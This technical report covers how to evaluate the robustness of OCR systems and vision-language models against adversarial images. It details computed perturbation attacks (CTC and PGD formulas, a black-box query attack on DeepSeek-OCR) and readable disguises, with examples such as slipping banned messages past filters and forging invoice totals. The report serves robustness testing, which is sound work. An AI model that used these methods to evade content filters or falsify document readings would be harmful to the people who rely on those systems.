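# Testing how well vision-based OCR withstands adversarial images, using a held-out hard test set

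## What the test measures and what is hidden from whom

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of text, such as a scan, photograph or screenshot, into characters that a computer can search and edit. In this report, an OCR system is any program that does this, whether it is a dedicated recognizer or a general AI model that also accepts images. Someone can alter an image so that either kind of system misreads the text but people can still read it. One way to measure how well a system resists such images is to test it on a held-out hard set, which contains difficult cases that the evaluator hides from everyone who trains the system or generates attacks for its training.

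### From single characters to whole pages

Older recognizers work character by character. They find the blocks of text on a page, cut them into lines and then into single characters, and classify each character by features such as closed loops and the direction of strokes. If they cut the characters wrongly, they misread the text. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, contrast this with the newer version of Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR program, which takes a whole line as input. Its neural network steps across the line and, at each position, gives a probability for every character in its alphabet. A search then picks the most probable string. Because there are usually more positions than characters, the decoder merges repeats and drops blanks, so the sequence c, a, a, blank, t, t becomes "cat".

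A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and generates text, can do every step of OCR itself. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how OCR developed from line recognizers to VLMs that transcribe a full document page and mark up its structure. They attack DeepSeek-OCR, which uses one generative model for layout, text detection and recognition.

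VLMs can also produce fluent passages that are not on the page, because they generate text as a language model does. A human checker is less likely to notice these errors than garbled text. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five VLMs with two traditional OCR systems on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. On images with altered characters, every VLM strayed further from the displayed text than either traditional system did, in both languages.

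OCR output often goes unchecked by humans into databases, search and retrieval systems, and AI agents that act on it. Businesses use OCR to enter invoices, and police forces use it to read number plates, where an error can mean a fine for the wrong driver. Song and Shmatikov altered the image of an email so that Tesseract read the date of a dinner as Thursday, May 21 instead of Tuesday, May 19. A similar change to the amount on an invoice could lead to a wrong payment. Song and Shmatikov also fed Tesseract's output to a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. On 250 reviews that the program had classified correctly, its accuracy fell to 5% when the text came from altered images.

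### Two kinds of adversarial image

An adversarial image is one that somebody has made or chosen so that the OCR system misreads text that people can still read. If people cannot read the text either, the image is illegible, and failing on it shows no special weakness in the system. The definition includes chosen images because an attacker can collect images that happen to defeat the system. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue more generally in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, and need not be special in any other way.

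A computed perturbation is a small pixel change that an attacker finds by optimizing against a model's output. In Song and Shmatikov's best-known example, a few faint marks on an image of the word "hire" make Tesseract return "fire". They tested 120 pairs of antonyms in 16 fonts, and in most fonts Tesseract read more than 90% of the words as their opposites.

VLMs are open to the same kind of attack. Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, printed the word "confidential" repeatedly across document pages as a pale watermark and let an optimizer change only the pixels inside its strokes, which cover about 8% of the page. With the ordinary watermark, the VLM Qwen2.5-VL gave exactly the right answer to 82.7% of questions about the pages. With the optimized one it managed 2.0%. Random noise of similar strength in the same strokes left it at 81.8%, so clutter alone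 does not explain the collapse. Fifteen volunteers judged all the original text readable in 97.9% of their ratings, against 98.4% for the ordinary watermark. (The change was small in area more than in strength: a pixel could shift by up to half the brightness range.)

A readable disguise visibly changes how text looks, in a way that people can still read but the model cannot. The simplest example is mirrored text, and another is letters formed from patterns of dots. In *ArmorOCR*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) made matched pairs of images with the same words in the same places, one plain and one disguised, and gave them to Qwen3-VL-8B, a later model in the same family. Across 100 pairs, mirroring cut its accuracy from 99% to 2%. The model still located the text almost as precisely, so it was finding the words but failing to read them.

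Other disguises work similarly. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports that scores are near-perfect on clean text but fall sharply once the characters are cut or overlapped, in both alphabetic and logographic scripts. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues laid sharply outlined text over softly shaded text in 300 images. People read both layers. At full size, six closed models from three families mostly read the outlined layer and almost never extracted all of the shaded one. They could read the shaded text once the researchers shrank the image to 64 by 64 pixels.

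Gilmer and colleagues give a good reason to think that a visible disguise is no less of a threat than a hidden one. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, because the viewers want the match and do not mind the tampering. The attacker has to preserve the content but does not need to hide the change. The same is true of someone who posts a banned message as an image and wants people to read it.

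The more important difference for test design is how each kind of adversarial image depends on the model. A computed perturbation is made using a particular model, whereas a person can mirror a line of text without knowing anything about the system that will read it. What the attacker can see therefore matters a great deal for computed perturbations and less for changes like mirroring.

### Three parties, and two meanings of "attacker"

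A robustness test involves three roles. The developer trains the OCR system, the attacker produces images meant to defeat it, and the evaluator builds the test and scores the result. One team can fill all three. Cao and colleagues trained a model called ArmorOCR, synthesized the adversarial images for its training, and built AdvSpot, the 383-image benchmark on which they report its main results. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VACoT*, likewise trained a system and assembled AdvOCR, a set of 100 hard questions, to test it. Neither arrangement is improper, but when one team holds all three roles, their separation depends on the team's own record-keeping, and a reader has to ask what information was available in each role.

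The word "attacker" needs particular care, because researchers use it for two quite different things.

In adversarial training, the attacker is a piece of software. Adversarial training means generating adversarial images while the model is learning and adding them, with the correct answers, to its training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the whole procedure into one expression:

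min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y the correct answer, θ the model's parameters, L a measure of how wrong the model is, and S the set of changes the attack may make. The inner part looks for the change δ that makes the model most wrong, and the outer part adjusts the model to make that error as small as possible on average (E is the average over images). The algorithms that do the inner search are called "adversaries", but the developer uses them to train the model. They produce training attacks, which are distinct from the test attacks used only to measure the system.

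Hiding the test set from this attacker is ordinary good practice. If the procedure could use the test images, the developer would be training on the test, and a high score might reflect only familiarity with those images.

In deployment, the attacker is an outsider who wants the system to fail, and attackers vary in how much they know about the system. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, separates white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, which assume little or no knowledge beyond the ability to submit inputs and see results. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Sun and colleagues study a strict black-box case, in which the attacker submits an image and sees only the text the system returns.

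Withholding things from this second attacker makes the test easier to pass. Mądry and colleagues measured the effect on a network that classifies small photographs. Its accuracy was 46% against white-box attacks and more than 64% against weaker attacks made without direct access to the network. In OCR, Sun and colleagues' text-only attack did not reach its success threshold on any of the nine pages in their pilot. A developer who tested against that attack alone could report a perfect record on those pages, but this would be little evidence of how well the model withstands an attacker who has its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior.

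Withholding the images has a similar effect. An attacker who can repeatedly alter a test page and see what the system returns will find failures that a finished image misses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats resistance to attacks that ignore the particular defense as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A set of images finished before a system was built can contain only attacks of that kind against it.

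Hiding the test set from the training procedure is a merit of the test, but hiding it from the outside attacker limits what the score can show. When an evaluator reports that the attacker never saw the test set, it therefore matters which attacker that was. The table compares an ordinary held-out test with a worst-case test, in which the outside attacker has the full knowledge that NIST's white-box definition assumes.

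| Test | Party | Test images | Attack families in the test | Model weights | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out | Developer, with the training attacks | No | No | Yes | On its own images; only the score on the test |
| Ordinary held-out | Outside attacker | No | No | No | No |
| Ordinary held-out | Evaluator | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Worst-case | Developer, with the training attacks | No, they come after training | Yes, in the stated threat model | Yes | On its own images; results after the test |
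| Worst-case | Outside attacker | Yes, and may alter them | Yes, and may devise new ones | Yes | Yes |
| Worst-case | Evaluator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attack family is a group of attacks that share a mechanism and differ only in their settings. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In a worst-case test, the threat model is public and the attacker must stay within it.

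Real tests do not always fit neatly into these rows. Developers often know which families a held-out test uses but not the settings. In one experiment, Cao and colleagues trained ArmorOCR on letters encoded by dot size and tested it on letters encoded by dot density. Closed commercial models are harder to test because an outside evaluator cannot access their weights. The evaluator can still run attacks that use only the outputs, but such a test falls short of the worst case in the table.

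### Accuracy, character error rate and robust accuracy

Accuracy is the share of images that the system reads correctly, and it depends on how the evaluator defines "correctly". An exact-match rule requires the output to equal the true text. On AdvSpot, Cao and colleagues accept any answer that contains the right string, so extra words don't lower a model's score.

A page with one wrong letter scores zero on accuracy. The character error rate (CER) is a finer measure. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the true text, divided by the number of characters in the true text. If an invoice line reads "TOTAL 150.00", which is 12 characters with the space, and the system returns "T0TAL 15.00", correcting the output takes one substitution (a letter O for the zero in the first word) and one insertion (the missing 0 in the amount). The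 CER is 2/12, or about 17%.

The two errors in this example count equally, although the first is harmless and the second changes the bill by a factor of ten. A low CER can therefore hide a successful attack. Reading "hire" as "fire" gives a CER of 25% on the word alone but 0.05% on an otherwise perfect page of 2,000 characters.

CER can also go above 100%, because extra characters in the output count as errors. In one of Sun and colleagues' demonstrations, DeepSeek-OCR fell into a loop on an altered page and its output grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411. If the shorter output is taken as the true text, matching it requires deleting at least 19,636 characters, so the CER is above 250%.

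Robust accuracy is accuracy on adversarial images. It should be reported with accuracy on clean versions of the same images, because if a system cannot read the clean image, the attack did not cause its failure. Clean accuracy also does not reliably predict robust accuracy. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) compared 18 models on degraded images and found that higher clean accuracy did not necessarily go with stronger robustness.

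Newer models are not reliably better. On AdvSpot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5%, 24.9% and 22.9%. With 383 images, these differences are too small to show a decline, but they show no progress. The best general model in the comparison, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 47.6%, and ArmorOCR, which its developers trained for such images, scored 57.1%.

Robust accuracy always depends on which images are tested. Cao and colleagues ran the same nine models on several benchmarks, and the ranking changed. GLM-5.3-Flash beat Gemini 3 Flash on AdvOCR by 38% to 30% but lost to it on AdvSpot by 35.2% to 45.2%. Both sets consist of adversarial text, yet a buyer who saw only one of them would choose a different model depending on which it was.

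If a system reads 90% of a held-out hard set correctly, that score describes its performance on those images. The developer will want to claim more, perhaps that the system can read new images from the same attack families, that it can read images from families it has never encountered, or that it can withstand a determined attacker who has studied it. Which of these claims does the score support?

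## Describing the attacker and generating the attacks

An OCR system can do well against one attacker and fail almost completely against another, so the evaluator has to describe the attacker before making any images. This description, called the threat model, needs to state what the attacker wants, what they know about the system, how far they may change an image, and how many times they may submit an image and see the result. A complete threat model might read: "The attacker wants the system to return a false total of their choosing for an invoice. They see only the text that the system returns, may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, and may submit 181 images per page."

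### What each choice does to the score

An attacker may want any misreading (an untargeted attack) or one particular string (a targeted attack). Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, made adversarial images using a network that reads Chinese and then gave them to Tesseract, a system the images were not designed for. One version of the attack changed Tesseract's output on every image (100% untargeted success) but never produced the intended text (0% targeted success). The untargeted rate matters to an archive that needs searchable pages, while the targeted rate matters more to a firm worried about forged invoices.

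An untargeted attack also needs a rule for what counts as a misreading. Sun and colleagues count an attack on a page as successful only if the output is not empty and its similarity to the original output, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.05 or less. In the demonstration where DeepSeek-OCR fell into a loop, the similarity was 0.057, so this rule would count the attack as a failure even though the transcript was useless. A rule this strict can make a system look more robust than it is. Empty outputs need a separate count, because Tesseract returns nothing for images it classifies as too noisy, and losing a page is a different kind of harm from misreading it.

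The attacker's knowledge determines which methods are available. An attacker with the model's weights can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would raise or lower the model's error. An attacker who sees only confidence scores has to estimate the gradient from repeated queries, and one who sees only the returned text has even less information. A high score against an attacker who sees only text is little evidence that the model would withstand one who has its weights.

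The attacker's knowledge also covers the steps before recognition. Song and Shmatikov assumed that the attacker knew Tesseract's whole pipeline, including how it prepares images. Their images did not fool OCRopus, which uses a similar kind of neural network. OCRopus first turns every pixel fully black or fully white, which removes almost all of the perturbation. This is weak evidence that OCRopus is robust, since an attacker who knew about that step could have planned for it.

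The limit on change is usually a number, ε, that caps either the change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) or the overall change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes (the ℓ2 norm). A score holds only for the limit at which it was measured, so Sun and colleagues plan to report results at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. They also point out that saving an image as a JPEG after the attack can push some pixels past the limit, so the evaluator should say whether the limit applies before or after saving. Neither norm measures whether people can still read the text, and even faint noise is easy to see on a clean white page.

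More queries can only help an attacker who keeps the best image found so far, so a score measured against an attacker with 181 queries may overstate how well the OCR system withstands one with 10,000. The query total should include every query, even those that return nothing.

### From one label to a string

Attacks on OCR grew out of attacks on image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. The attacker computes the classifier's error on the correct label, uses the gradient to alter the image so that the error rises, and stops when the predicted label changes. Each of these steps is harder with OCR because its output is a string.

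Because a line recognizer merges repeats and drops blanks, many different sequences of characters, called alignments, collapse into the same string. The string's probability is the sum over all of them:

p(t | x) = sum over alignments a of t [ y₁(a₁) × y₂(a₂) × … × y_M(a_M) ]

Here x is the image, t the string, M the number of positions, and yᵢ(aᵢ) the probability the model gives to character aᵢ at position i. The attacker works with the error −log p(t | x), known as the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss.

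To see why the sum matters, suppose there are two positions, and at each the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a blank and 0.4 to the letter "a". The most likely single alignment is two blanks, with a probability of 0.36. But three alignments produce the string "a" (a then a, a then blank, blank then a), and their total probability is 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64. An attacker trying to erase the letter who looked only at the most likely alignment would think the attack had succeeded, but a decoder that adds up the alignments would still return "a".

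A targeted attack must also get the whole string right, including its length. The network reads each letter in the context of its neighbors, so the same letter change can require different perturbations in different words. Song and Shmatikov explain that a perturbation that turns "include" into "exclude" may not turn "internally" into "externally", although both attacks change "in" to "ex". The attacker therefore cannot paste in ready-made adversarial letters and has to optimize each line separately.

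Context can also help the attacker. Chen, Sun and Xu (2020), in *FAWA*, hid their perturbations inside watermarks. In one experiment, they placed the watermark about 10 pixels to the right of the target letter, without touching it, and changed how the model read that letter in 36% to 83% of cases, depending on the font. They always succeeded when the watermark was over the letter.

Newer recognizers generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the image and the tokens before it. *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* (Beerens and Higham, 2023) adapts classifier attacks to one such model, TrOCR, by adding up the error over all the tokens in the line. In one example, a change too faint to notice makes TrOCR read "not" as "now" in the handwritten sentence "A robot may not injure a human being".

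Attacking TrOCR first required rewriting the software that prepares its images and the loop that generates its text, because neither allowed gradients to be computed back to the pixels. If an evaluator overlooks a break like this in the gradient computation, the attack fails for a technical reason and the system looks robust.

### Searching for the change

One way to attack is to look for the smallest change that alters the text:

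minimize ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and every pixel of x + δ lying between 0 and 1

Here f is the OCR system, y the true text, δ the change to the image and ‖δ‖ its size. For a targeted attack, f(x + δ) = t replaces the first condition, where t is the chosen string. The output jumps abruptly from one string to another, so this condition gives the optimizer no slope to follow. Song and Shmatikov therefore replaced it with the CTC loss for the chosen string, which changes smoothly:

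minimize c × L(x + δ, t) + ‖δ‖²

The constant c weights the misreading against the size of the change. Chen and colleagues confirmed that with a smaller c, the optimizer finds fainter changes but needs more steps.

The other common approach fixes the limit in advance and looks for the most damaging change within it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the method that Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training, repeats one update:

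xᵢ₊₁ = Proj[ xᵢ + α × sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)) ]

At each step the attacker computes the gradient ∇L of the error on the true text, keeps only its sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by the same small amount α in the direction that raises the error. The projection, Proj, then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or has left the valid range. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the error on the chosen string and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

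If the limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a gray pixel at 0.200 can end up anywhere between 0.169 and 0.231. With a step size of α = 2/255, it can reach either end in four steps. A white pixel at 1.000 can only get darker, and can go no lower than 0.969. Since most of a printed page is white, the attacker can change most pixels in only one direction.

The smallest-change search gives a distance for each image, while PGD gives the share of images that the system still reads correctly at a chosen limit. With either method, a successful attack proves that a damaging change exists, but when an attack fails, a better search might still have found one. Robust accuracy measured with any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the best possible attack under the same threat model.

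### Attacks on OCR from 2018 to 2023

Song and Shmatikov used the smallest-change method for the word swaps that made Tesseract read "hire" as "fire". They chose 120 pairs of antonyms from a dictionary, all differing by only a few letters (at most two for words of up to five letters, and at most four for the longest). The high success rates therefore apply to words that look alike, and might not hold for arbitrary replacements. Still, words from this list appear in 2,207 of the 7,945 emails in a public collection of Hillary Clinton's correspondence.

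The attack was mostly limited to digital images. Song and Shmatikov printed a perturbed image of the word "superiority", scanned it, and got Tesseract to read it as "inferiority". But the perturbation had to be about five times larger than usual to survive scanning, and Tesseract generally rejects images that noisy.

Chen and Xu used watermarks to hide perturbations that would stand out on white paper. They attacked a Chinese recognizer with images of 158 sentences, trying to make it misread one character in each as a similar-looking character of opposite meaning. The recognizer produced the chosen text for 92.4% of the images when noise could go anywhere on the line, but for only 60.8% when the noise was confined to a watermark in the center. Much of that drop probably came from the watermark's fixed position, because noise confined to the edges of the characters, made to look like a printing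 defect, succeeded 87.3% of the time.

For the later FAWA attack, Chen and colleagues chose the watermark's position by first running an ordinary attack to see where its changes clustered. They then placed the watermark there and optimized inside it. Against Calamari-OCR, an open-source recognizer for English, FAWA produced the chosen text every time. It needed 60% less perturbation and 78% fewer steps on average than attacks that could change the whole image. The gray of the watermark lowers the contrast that the attack has to overcome, so limiting where an attacker may draw does not always make the system safer.

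Beerens and Higham tested the smallest version of TrOCR on a standard set of 1,861 handwriting images. Their untargeted attacks pushed the CER above 100% with changes they judged invisible, though they did not check this with readers. For targeted attacks, they picked one token at random in each line and tried to replace it with the model's tenth most likely choice for that position. The best method succeeded on 25.7% of the images. This rate depends heavily on the target, since a second-choice token would be easier to reach and a random word from the vocabulary would usually be harder.

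The other two targeted methods tested had the same full access to the model but succeeded on only 8.5% and 8.4% of the images. An evaluator who had run either one alone would have reported that TrOCR withstood more than 91% of the attacks, when the true figure was below 75%. The best method also depends on the limit on perturbation size. In the untargeted tests, an attack that seeks the smallest change to the tokens did the most damage at small sizes, but a simple one-step gradient attack overtook it once the CER had passed 100%. An evaluator also cannot scale up an attack made for a smaller limit, because the best targeted perturbations stopped working when enlarged.

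### An attack that sees only the returned text

All these attackers had the model's weights. Sun and colleagues' attack on DeepSeek-OCR follows the same idea as PGD, but works without a gradient because it has access only to the returned text.

It begins by submitting the clean page and recording the output, y₀. The attacker then needs a number that shows how far any later output has moved from y₀, and can calculate one from the two strings alone:

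ρ(a, b) = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

M is the total length of the matching blocks in strings a and b, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. For "hire" and "fire", the matching block is "ire", so ρ = 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75. Identical strings score 1, and strings with no characters in common score 0. An untargeted attack minimizes ρ(f(x′), y₀), where x′ is the altered page. A targeted attack minimizes 1 − ρ(f(x′), t), which is zero when the output equals the chosen string t.

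This measure, ρ, also falls when the output gets longer. DeepSeek-OCR's looping output was about three and a half times as long as the original, so ρ could not have been higher than 0.44 even if the output had contained the original text intact. Sun and colleagues therefore use ρ only to steer the attack and measure the damage separately with edit distance, on which CER is based. Scoring an attack by the same quantity it optimizes would make it look more effective than it is.

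To decide how to change the page, the attacker could nudge one pixel up and down, compare the two outputs, and move on to the next. A color image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than 3 million values, so a single step would take over 6 million queries. Sun and colleagues instead change all the pixels at once, using random patterns of noise:

ĝ = (1/q) × sum over i = 1 to q of [ (L(x′ + h uᵢ) − L(x′ − h uᵢ)) / 2h ] × uᵢ

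Each uᵢ is a random pattern, h is its strength, q is the number of patterns and L is the loss based on ρ. The attacker submits the page twice for each pattern, once with the pattern added and once with it subtracted. The estimated gradient ĝ is the average of the patterns, each weighted in proportion to the first loss minus the second. A negative difference reverses the pattern's direction.

The patterns must be strong enough to change the text the model returns. The system rounds pixels to 256 levels and compresses the page as a JPEG, so a very faint pattern can disappear before the model reads it. If the model then returns the same text for both versions, the difference is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the two queries.

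The attacker next moves the page against ĝ, to reduce the loss, using the Adam optimizer, which smooths out noisy estimates by averaging them over several steps. A projection brings the result back within the limits:

Π(x′) = clip( x + clip(x′ − x, −ε, ε), 0, 1 )

The inner clip keeps every pixel within ε of its value in the original page x, and the outer clip keeps it between black and white. The attacker then submits the new page, keeps it if it is the best so far, and repeats.

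The main setting uses four patterns per step and 20 steps, with ε = 8/255. Each step takes 2 × 4 queries to test the patterns and one to check the result. With the initial query on the clean page, the budget is 1 + (2 × 4 + 1) × 20 = 181 queries per page. This number does not depend on the size of the page, which makes the attack practical, but the search is very rough because the whole run tests only 80 random directions in a space with millions of dimensions. This may partly explain why no page reached the success threshold in the pilot.

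### Random changes as a control

An attack's success rate means little unless we know how much damage an unoptimized change of the same kind would do. Chen and Xu found that an unoptimized watermark made their recognizer misread 37.9% of the sentences. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Calamari-OCR read all the clean text correctly, but plain watermarks cut its accuracy to between 53% and 77% in four fonts and to 6.6% in the thin-stroked Courier. Almost any watermark would count as a successful untargeted attack on Courier text, so a high untargeted success rate there would not be evidence that the optimizer had helped.

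Producing a chosen word is much better evidence of optimization. Chen and colleagues also ran their method with the true text as the target, and the slightly adjusted watermarks brought accuracy back to 100% in every font. The optimizer could both cause and correct misreadings, which clutter alone cannot do.

In *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen Tien and Le (2025) directly compared random and optimized changes. They studied models that take the output of an OCR system, including the box around each piece of text, and pick out facts such as names and totals. They shifted the boxes either at random or by optimizing the shifts with PGD. To keep the shifts modest, they required the area shared by the old and new boxes to be at least 60% of the total area the two boxes covered.

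On a set of scanned forms, random shifts lowered LayoutLMv3's F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false items) by 7.9 points, and optimized shifts lowered it by 13.3. The gap widened with a tighter limit on the shifts. When shifted boxes had to overlap their original positions by at least 90%, random shifts lowered the score by only 0.5 points, but optimized shifts still lowered it by 6.5. A tester who tried only random shifts would have concluded that layout errors this small hardly matter.

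The comparison can also expose a weak attack. When Nguyen Tien and Le moved the pixels along with the boxes, random shifts lowered performance on the same forms by 16.2 points, while optimized shifts lowered it by 13.2. Adding an image effect, such as blur or shadow, did not reverse the order. These results contradict the paper's claim that PGD beats random shifts in every model. One possible reason is that the optimizer searched over box positions without accounting for the effect of moving the pixels. Whatever the cause, an optimized attack that does less harm than random changes has not found the worst case, so its score overstates the system's robustness.

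Random changes are useful in an evaluation, but they cannot replace an attack because they are made without searching for the system's weak points. For their full experiment, Sun and colleagues plan to add noise, blur and JPEG compression as controls, and to read each clean page ten times to measure how much the output varies when the image stays the same.

### A taxonomy of readable disguises

Some attacks disguise text but leave it readable to people. For these, the attacker's knowledge of the model and number of queries hardly matter, and the limit is legibility instead of pixel change. The threat model therefore has to list the disguises the attacker may use and the range of settings for each, such as the angle of rotation or the size of the dots.

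AdvSpot offers a ready-made list of adversarial image types. Cao and colleagues collected its images from real-world sources and sorted them into five categories and thirteen types according to why models fail on them. The table gives the accuracy on each type for the two models with the highest overall scores, Gemini 3.6 Flash and the specially trained ArmorOCR.

| Category | Type | What happens to the text | Gemini 3.6 Flash | ArmorOCR |
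|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial manipulation | Rotated text | Turned or shown in perspective | 65.7% | 54.3% |
| Spatial manipulation | Mirrored text | Flipped horizontally or vertically | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| Spatial manipulation | Tiny text | Fills a very small part of the image | 77.1% | 57.1% |
| Glyph variations | Stylized glyphs | Strokes split, cut off or partly covered | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Glyph variations | Handwritten text | Irregular, joined or exaggerated writing | 66.7% | 46.7% |
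| Image degradation | Capture artifacts | Motion blur, reflections or bad exposure | 73.3% | 43.3% |
| Image degradation | Post-processing artifacts | Compression, noise or blur added later | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Visual encoding | Symbol-based | Letters built from arrangements of symbols | 8.6% | 68.6% |
| Visual encoding | Dot-pattern | Letters formed by the position, size or density of dots | 40.0% | 63.3% |
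| Visual encoding | Line-pattern | Letters formed by the direction, length or width of lines | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Contextual blending | AI-generated fusion | Letters merged into the scene of a generated image | 8.6% | 82.9% |
| Contextual blending | Low contrast | Text nearly the same color as its background | 74.3% | 42.9% |
| Contextual blending | Pattern overlay | Lines, dots or textures laid over the text | 33.3% | 66.7% |

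Motion blur and compression usually happen by accident, and most people with untidy handwriting are not trying to hide anything. These types still belong in a test because an attacker can choose such images, but an evaluator who wants to measure deliberate disguise should report them separately.

The types also interfere with reading in different ways. Qwen3-VL-8B could still locate the mirrored text that it failed to read. But when Cao and colleagues blended the text into an AI-generated scene, the overlap between the model's box and the correct one fell from 92% to 41%, so the model often failed to find the text. A developer would need a different fix for each failure.

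ArmorOCR leads overall, but not on every type. It beats Gemini 3.6 Flash on six types, often by a wide margin, and loses on the other seven. Each type has only 30 or 35 examples, so one answer changes a score by about three percentage points, but most of the gaps are much larger than that. A test with more blurred photographs and fewer coded letters could put Gemini ahead.

### Why one evaluation needs both kinds

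A test that uses only computed perturbations leaves out most ways to disguise text. Mirroring a line of black text on white paper changes many pixels from black to white or from white to black, which is about 32 times the change that a limit of 8/255 allows. A system could resist every change within that limit and still fail to read mirrored text.

A test of disguises misses other failures, because nobody has aimed the images at the particular system. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, for example, the ordinary watermark gave little sign of the weakness that the optimized one exposed. (The optimized watermark belongs to both kinds at once, since it is visible and computed. For a test, it is safer to class it by how it was made, because that determines which systems it is likely to fool.)

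An attacker who wants to get a banned message past a filter probably has little reason to run an optimizer, since any misreading will do and mirroring the text is easier. An invoice fraudster who wants the system to return a chosen number usually needs optimization. Mirroring the total gives little control over that number and would attract attention from anyone who looked at the page.

The evaluation should therefore include both kinds of attack but score them separately, so that a strong result on one cannot hide a weak result on the other. Evaluators can reuse a stored mirrored or dotted image on any system, but a perturbation computed for one model may have little effect on another.

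## Selecting the hard images

Ordinary OCR benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer separate good systems. Xu and colleagues point out that leading models score above 90% on the usual chart and document tests. Even the fairly small Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 95.7% on DocVQA, a set of questions about document images. If one system reads 960 of 1,000 images correctly and another reads 970, then at least 930 images were read correctly by both, and at most 70 help to tell the systems apart.

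Evaluators filter for difficulty by dropping the images that current models read easily. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) gives some evidence that this helps. Compared with randomly chosen texts, deliberately difficult ones separated models more clearly and produced a ranking closer to the one from the full collection. But if evaluators use a model to pick the difficult images, that model's score on the finished set will tend to be too low.

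### Where the candidates come from

Images that a working OCR system has already misread are one source of realistic candidates. These logged failures show what people do to text, including tricks that researchers might not think of. However, a log contains only the failures that somebody noticed, and it reflects the weaknesses of the system that produced it. Xu and colleagues started AdvOCR from manually reviewed failures and well-known examples from the internet. For AdvSpot, Cao and colleagues instead collected tens of thousands of real-world images that might contain adversarial text, whether or not a model had failed on them. Two people then annotated each image independently, and the team kept only the text regions on which both annotators agreed.

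Evaluators can also ask people to make hard examples while a model is running. They see at once whether the model got an example right and keep trying until it fails. This can reveal weaknesses that nobody has recorded, but it is slow and expensive, and it tailors the test to one model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied two language benchmarks written this way. In one, ANLI, the writers worked against RoBERTa-Large for two of the three rounds. Most models scored about as well as guessing on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below that. The comparison covers only two target models, so it is suggestive at best.

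Synthetic generation gives the evaluator the most control. A program draws known text in a chosen disguise, so the correct answer is certain and each image can be paired with a plain version of the same text. On matched pairs made by Cao and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 99.4% on the plain images to 25.8% across all five disguises. The disguises alone made the images hard, so no model was needed to select them. Difficulty varied by disguise, and the model still read 74% of the texts that had only a pattern laid over them. However, a generator produces only the disguises its programmer thought of.

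### From 1,241 images to 100 questions

AdvOCR, which Xu and colleagues published in December 2025, combines all these methods. They began with 1,241 images and removed those that Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-5 could read, which left about 200. They sorted these by hand and picked the most representative images in each category. Then they removed sensitive information and made more images based on the patterns they had seen. The final test set has 100 questions in English and Chinese, half about real-world images and half about synthetic ones.

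Each question had to ask about something visible in the image, require no complicated reasoning, and have a single clear answer. It also had to be worded to draw a wrong or uncertain response from GPT-5. Since GPT-5 helped select the images as well, it influenced both the images and the questions in the set.

The filtering rule is unclear. Xu and colleagues write that they "sequentially remove images that can be correctly recognized by both" models. This could mean that they removed an image only if both models read it correctly, so an image was kept if either model failed. It could also mean that they ran the models one after the other and removed any image that either read correctly, so an image was kept only if both failed. The word "both" supports the first reading, but "sequentially" supports the second.

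### How filtering lowers a model's score

Suppose Model A and Model B each read 80% of 1,000 images correctly, and their errors are independent, so B is no more likely to misread the images A misreads than any others. An evaluator runs Model A and keeps the 200 images it misreads. Model A scores 0% on this set by construction, while Model B still scores 80%, reading 160 images correctly. The "hard" set therefore puts two equally accurate models 80 points apart, and it is no harder for Model B than the original collection.

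Real models tend to fail on the same images, which shrinks the gap. If φ is the correlation between the two models' errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if the models always fail together), Model B's score on the filtered set is:

0.8 × (1 − φ)

With φ = 0.5, Model B misreads 120 of the 200 images and scores 40%. With φ = 1, it misreads all of them, and both models score 0%. The filter is therefore fairest when the images are hard for every model, and most misleading when only the model used to select them misreads them.

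Chance can also narrow the gap. VLMs usually pick each token partly at random, so they may misread an image once and read it correctly the next time. Suppose that Model A always reads 700 of the images, always misreads 100, and reads the other 200 half the time. Its average accuracy is still 80%. A single filtering run will keep the 100 images the model always misreads and about 100 of those it reads half the time. On a retest, the model will read about 50 of that second group and score 25% on the filtered set, although the model has not changed.

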